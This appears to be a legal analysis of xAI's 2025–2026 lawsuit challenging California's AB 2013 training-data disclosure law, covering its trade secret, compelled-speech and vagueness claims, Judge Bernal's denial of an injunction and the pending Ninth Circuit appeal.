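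BSA also said that the reporting requirements went well beyond those in the European Union. AB 2013 does cover more developers, because the EU's duty applies only to general-purpose models. However, xAI and OpenAI have published more specific summaries for the EU than for California.

In a 2025 coalition letter against AB 412, which would make developers identify copyrighted works, CalChamber (2025) wrote that the bill was unnecessary because of "the very recent passage of AB 2013" and would undermine that law's "careful balance." This may have been a tactical argument, since an existing law is a convenient reason not to pass another. But it is hard to reconcile with CalChamber's warning a year earlier that AB 2013 left trade secrets unprotected, because legislators had not added a trade secret exemption since then.

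## Do the trade secret, free speech and vagueness objections hold up in court?

Legislators never added the trade secret exemption that industry groups wanted. On December 29, 2025, three days before the first summaries were due, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the omission. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. The judge ruled against the company largely because it had offered so little detail about its own data, and he left all three of its constitutional claims open.

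### A summary posted as a precaution

The day after suing, xAI posted a brief summary of its training data. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on January 16, describes the summary as a precaution, a "high-level, limited disclosure" that gave away no trade secrets. A preliminary injunction would block enforcement of the law while the lawsuit continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

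If the summary satisfied the law, xAI had complied without losing any secrets and had little to sue about. xAI's lawyers replied that there was a "material risk" that California would find the summary insufficient and demand more.

California argued that xAI had no standing, or right to bring the case. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed because xAI had complied only in part and clearly wanted to disclose nothing further, and because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. After a hearing on February 23, Bernal asked the state for a further filing. xAI complained that the state had still not told the court whether it planned to enforce the law, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026). Bernal denied the injunction on March 4.

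### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this rule also protects trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. xAI claimed that its datasets' sources and sizes, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It said employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for a limited time.

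xAI made two arguments that AB 2013 takes its property in trade secrets. The first was that the owner of a secret has a right to exclude others, much as a landowner does, and that publication permanently destroys this right. xAI's lawyers called that a taking regardless of the law's benefits. Their fallback was a balancing test, in which courts weigh the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic harm and the character of the government's action. xAI began developing models in spring 2023, before Irwin introduced her bill, and says it expected existing law to protect its secrets. That argument is stronger for Grok-1, released in November 2023, than for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI released in 2025, after Newsom had signed AB 2013.

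Bernal accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets," as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). But a company has to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in its field. PPC Land reports that xAI had conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use." It had not alleged that any of its datasets were unique, much larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal objected to its "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

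A company can describe a trade secret in a lawsuit without making it public, because courts can let the parties see confidential material while keeping it from everyone else. xAI cites such an order in its motion, one that protected OpenAI's training data in a copyright case. So xAI can probably repair this part of its case if it really has distinctive datasets to describe.

Mondaq's legal commentary *When Courts Become the Regulator* also argues that xAI has to explain why its situation is different, since OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without apparent difficulty. This argument is weaker than it looks, because neither summary names any datasets. They show that a vague summary reveals no secrets, which xAI already accepts, having posted one itself, but they don't show what a fuller summary would reveal.

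### Court websites and Justia

xAI's most specific illustration concerns legal data. Many developers might train on opinions from federal and state courts' websites, its lawyers wrote, while some might use less obvious sources, such as the Government Publishing Office or Justia, a free legal information site. Those sources might contain material that the courts' websites lack, which would give the developer an advantage.

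Suppose a developer trained a model on both the court websites and Justia. In its summary, it could describe the data as "publicly available court opinions and other legal documents." A rival would learn almost nothing from that, since anyone would expect a model that answers legal questions to be trained on court opinions. If the developer instead wrote "federal and state court websites, and Justia," the rival would know to check Justia for anything it had missed. AB 2013 requires "the sources or owners of the datasets," which favors the more specific description, but it requires them in a "high-level summary," which arguably permits the vaguer one.

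Even with the second version, the rival would not learn which Justia pages the developer discarded or how much weight it gave the rest. The rival would also learn little from the size of the data, because AB 2013 requires only a general range, and xAI has already published one for Grok 4.5 in its European summary.

Justia would make a poor trade secret on its own, because every competitor can find it. But xAI's lawyers cited a California federal court's ruling that a novel combination of public sources can be a trade secret, so a list of a hundred well-known websites might qualify even if no single entry did. They also gave the example of a developer that assembles legal briefs from non-public sources, which a rival could not download. However, they never wrote that xAI uses Justia or owns such a collection of briefs. They described only what some developer might do, and Bernal found that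 kind of generality inadequate.

At the February hearing, xAI's side compared training data to ingredients, according to LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed on California's side in the appeal. LASST's lawyers seized on this because ingredient labels are their own preferred comparison, but it does not clearly help either side. xAI's motion relies on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients. But Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on every can and still keeps its formula secret, because the words "natural flavors" cover the part that matters. xAI's property claim depends heavily on whether AB 2013 lets developers describe their data in equally general terms.

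### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, and it covers companies and plain statements of fact. A disclosure law's chances usually depend on which of three tests a court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains how the tests differ, and the table adds who favored each one in this case.

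| Test | When courts use it | What the law must satisfy | Who favored it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | It must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest; laws rarely survive | xAI |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | For commercial speech | It must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
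| *Zauderer* | For required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | It must be reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome; most laws survive | California and its supporters on appeal |

PPC Land mistakenly calls *Zauderer* a stricter standard than *Central Hudson* and reports that xAI wanted it. The mistake may come from Bernal, who wrote that xAI favored *Zauderer*. In its January motion, xAI had argued for strict scrutiny.

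### Is a training data summary commercial speech?

Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, which is speech tied to a commercial transaction. US courts protect commercial speech less strictly than other speech. The summaries AB 2013 requires are not advertisements, the standard example of commercial speech, but Bernal reasoned that they help people decide whether to use one company's model or another's, according to the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*.

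He drew on a 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to the news site PYMNTS, the court voted two to one to uphold an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report price and revenue data for medicines that cost more than $100 a month or have risen steeply in price. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they inform buyers about products on the market.

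xAI disliked this precedent enough to attack it directly. Three weeks after losing in front of Bernal, it urged the Supreme Court to take up the drug manufacturers' case. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), its lawyers argued that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a transaction, and that a company saying nothing proposes nothing. Without that limit, they wrote, states could make Hermès explain how it chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work. They called xAI's training process its "secret sauce."

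The worry about limits is reasonable, but even if all product information counts as commercial speech, a state must still pass one of the two easier tests. Bernal noted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a good enough reason to compel disclosure. LASST also pointed out that xAI dropped the word "usually" when quoting the Supreme Court opinion it relies on, which says commercial speech is "usually defined" as speech that only proposes a transaction. LASST's lawyers added that companies rarely want to make the disclosures that laws require of them. Tobacco companies, for example, must print health warnings even though they have no commercial motive to do so.

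xAI's most useful precedent may be a case that Musk's social network won. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought this would force companies to express opinions on politically charged questions. Most of AB 2013's topics are plain facts, such as dates and quantities, but two ask for purposes: how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why the developer cleaned them. LASST replied that nobody argues about why developers clean data. That is true of deleting duplicates. A developer that had filtered out websites it considered extremist would have a more contentious choice to explain, although it could probably describe the aim in general terms.

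### Whose words about bias?

xAI also argued that California wanted to influence what its models say. If so, the law would discriminate by viewpoint, which courts treat with particular suspicion. As evidence, its lawyers quoted the California Labor Federation's phrase about biased data, which a legislative analysis had reprinted. Bernal gave this little weight because no legislator had said the words and they are not in the statute. He found nothing in the law that regulates or censors models because of their training data.

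He was right about the phrase, but xAI had also quoted a passage from the same analysis in which legislative staff themselves wrote that transparency would help "identify and mitigate biases." Irwin had raised bias too, so the federation was not alone in citing it as a reason for the law. This does not show that anyone wanted to change Grok's politics. Irwin's example was medical, and Bernal used a similar one, writing that there is "nothing political" about a consumer wanting to know whether a model trained on certain medical data.

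xAI found further evidence of viewpoint discrimination in AB 2013's exemptions for security, aviation and defense systems. This seems weak. An autopilot does not express a viewpoint, and legislators had obvious practical reasons to keep military training data off public websites.

### Why xAI might still win on speech

Bernal was inclined to think the summaries would be factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test anyway, because the Supreme Court has mostly limited *Zauderer* to laws that correct misleading advertising.

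Under that test, xAI argued that consumers gain nothing from the law. Its lawyers wrote that buyers care how a model performs, and that most lack the expertise to judge one by the sources or size of its datasets. xAI already publishes "model cards" with test results, including results on political bias, and considers these cards far more useful. It also pointed out that the law covers models released since 2022 that few people still use. It argued that only competitors have the skill and motive to exploit the summaries.

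Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. The weaker argument that the summaries help only a few buyers a little is harder to dismiss, and Bernal did not try to. He wrote that the litigation might show that high-level summaries have limited use for important decisions, or that California could have achieved transparency with a less extensive law. For these reasons he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, but he did not find this likely enough to grant an injunction.

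The summaries published since January tell consumers so little that they could help xAI make that case. California could respond that developers have not fully complied and that proper summaries would be more useful. But the more detail the state demands, the stronger xAI's trade secret claim becomes. xAI has the same problem CalChamber had in 2024, because it describes the same facts as valuable to rivals and useless to customers.

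The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which campaigns for free speech, sided with California on appeal. Its summary of the brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for a "relaxed standard of review" for laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. The institute thinks AB 2013 meets that standard because it informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Stephany Kim, a legal fellow at the institute, said in the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies building generative AI systems should not also decide what the public gets to know about them.

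Ninth Circuit precedent solidly supports the institute's position. In 2019 the court applied *Zauderer* to a Berkeley ordinance on cell phone radiation warnings and rejected the idea that the test covers only misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this narrow reading a minority view. Bernal therefore seems to have held California to a stricter test than he had to. According to LASST, xAI no longer disputes that the summaries are factual and uncontroversial. If so, xAI will probably lose its free speech claim unless the judges accept its narrow view of *Zauderer* or of commercial speech.

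### Vagueness

The Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause requires laws to give fair notice of what they demand, and courts are stricter about this when a law affects speech. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point." A developer that collects material from the Creative Commons website might have to describe each collection, or it might only have to write "publicly available information on the internet." xAI's lawyers said the company could not tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words long or 100 pages.

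Bernal observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the industry finds the term ambiguous. He thought the twelve listed topics made up for any uncertainty in "high-level summary." But he answered only part of the objection, because people who know what a dataset is can still disagree about whether the public internet is one dataset or a million, and "data point" is even less clear.

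xAI also objected to the open-ended list of topics, as Chamber of Progress had in 2024. Bernal answered that the Ninth Circuit has upheld laws that list no factors at all, so an incomplete list is probably clear enough.

xAI's best textual point may be that the statute refers both to data used to "train" a system and to datasets used in its "development." Imagine that a developer examines three collections of legal documents, rejects two as too messy and trains on the third. It trained on one collection, but arguably used all three in development. Bernal did not resolve this. He wanted more evidence about what legislators intended and how the industry uses the two words.

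He also declined to decide whether developers must describe the data behind systems they license from other companies, because xAI had not alleged that it has any. He understood xAI to be challenging the law only as applied to itself, although the company had also argued in its January motion that AB 2013 was vague on its face.

Vagueness is the easiest of the three claims for California to fix. The attorney general could publish a model summary or say how much detail is enough, which would also show whether the state wants the information that xAI considers secret.

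### The appeal

xAI appealed on March 17, according to CAIDP, and filed its opening brief on May 15. It called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied on July 15 that AB 2013 gives consumers facts for choosing between models. "That is classic commercial speech," Bonta argued in a passage quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

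No trade association or other AI developer appears to have filed a brief for xAI, although the industry opposed AB 2013 in 2024. LASST says several entertainment trade associations joined its coalition on the other side. Other developers may have seen little reason to fight a law that they could apparently satisfy with a page of general statements.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free speech ruling for xAI could endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also require AI companies to disclose information. A ruling for xAI on trade secret or vagueness grounds would threaten them less. Even if the Ninth Circuit adopts the intermediate test, companies would have stronger grounds to challenge such laws than under *Zauderer*. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed LASST's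 brief, put xAI's chances of winning at "probably pretty low."

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. If it rules for California, the lawsuit will continue before Bernal, and xAI can try to supply the specifics he found missing.

The Supreme Court may also intervene through the Oregon drug case. On June 22 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear it, as Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports. The drug manufacturers want the justices to decide whether the intermediate test is enough for laws that fill gaps in what buyers know about a product. They also challenge the Ninth Circuit's view that companies in "highly regulated" industries cannot reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026). That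 reasoning would be harder to apply to xAI, because few laws regulated generative AI when the company began work in 2023. On free speech, however, Bernal relied heavily on the Oregon decision, and California would need a new argument if the justices overturned it.
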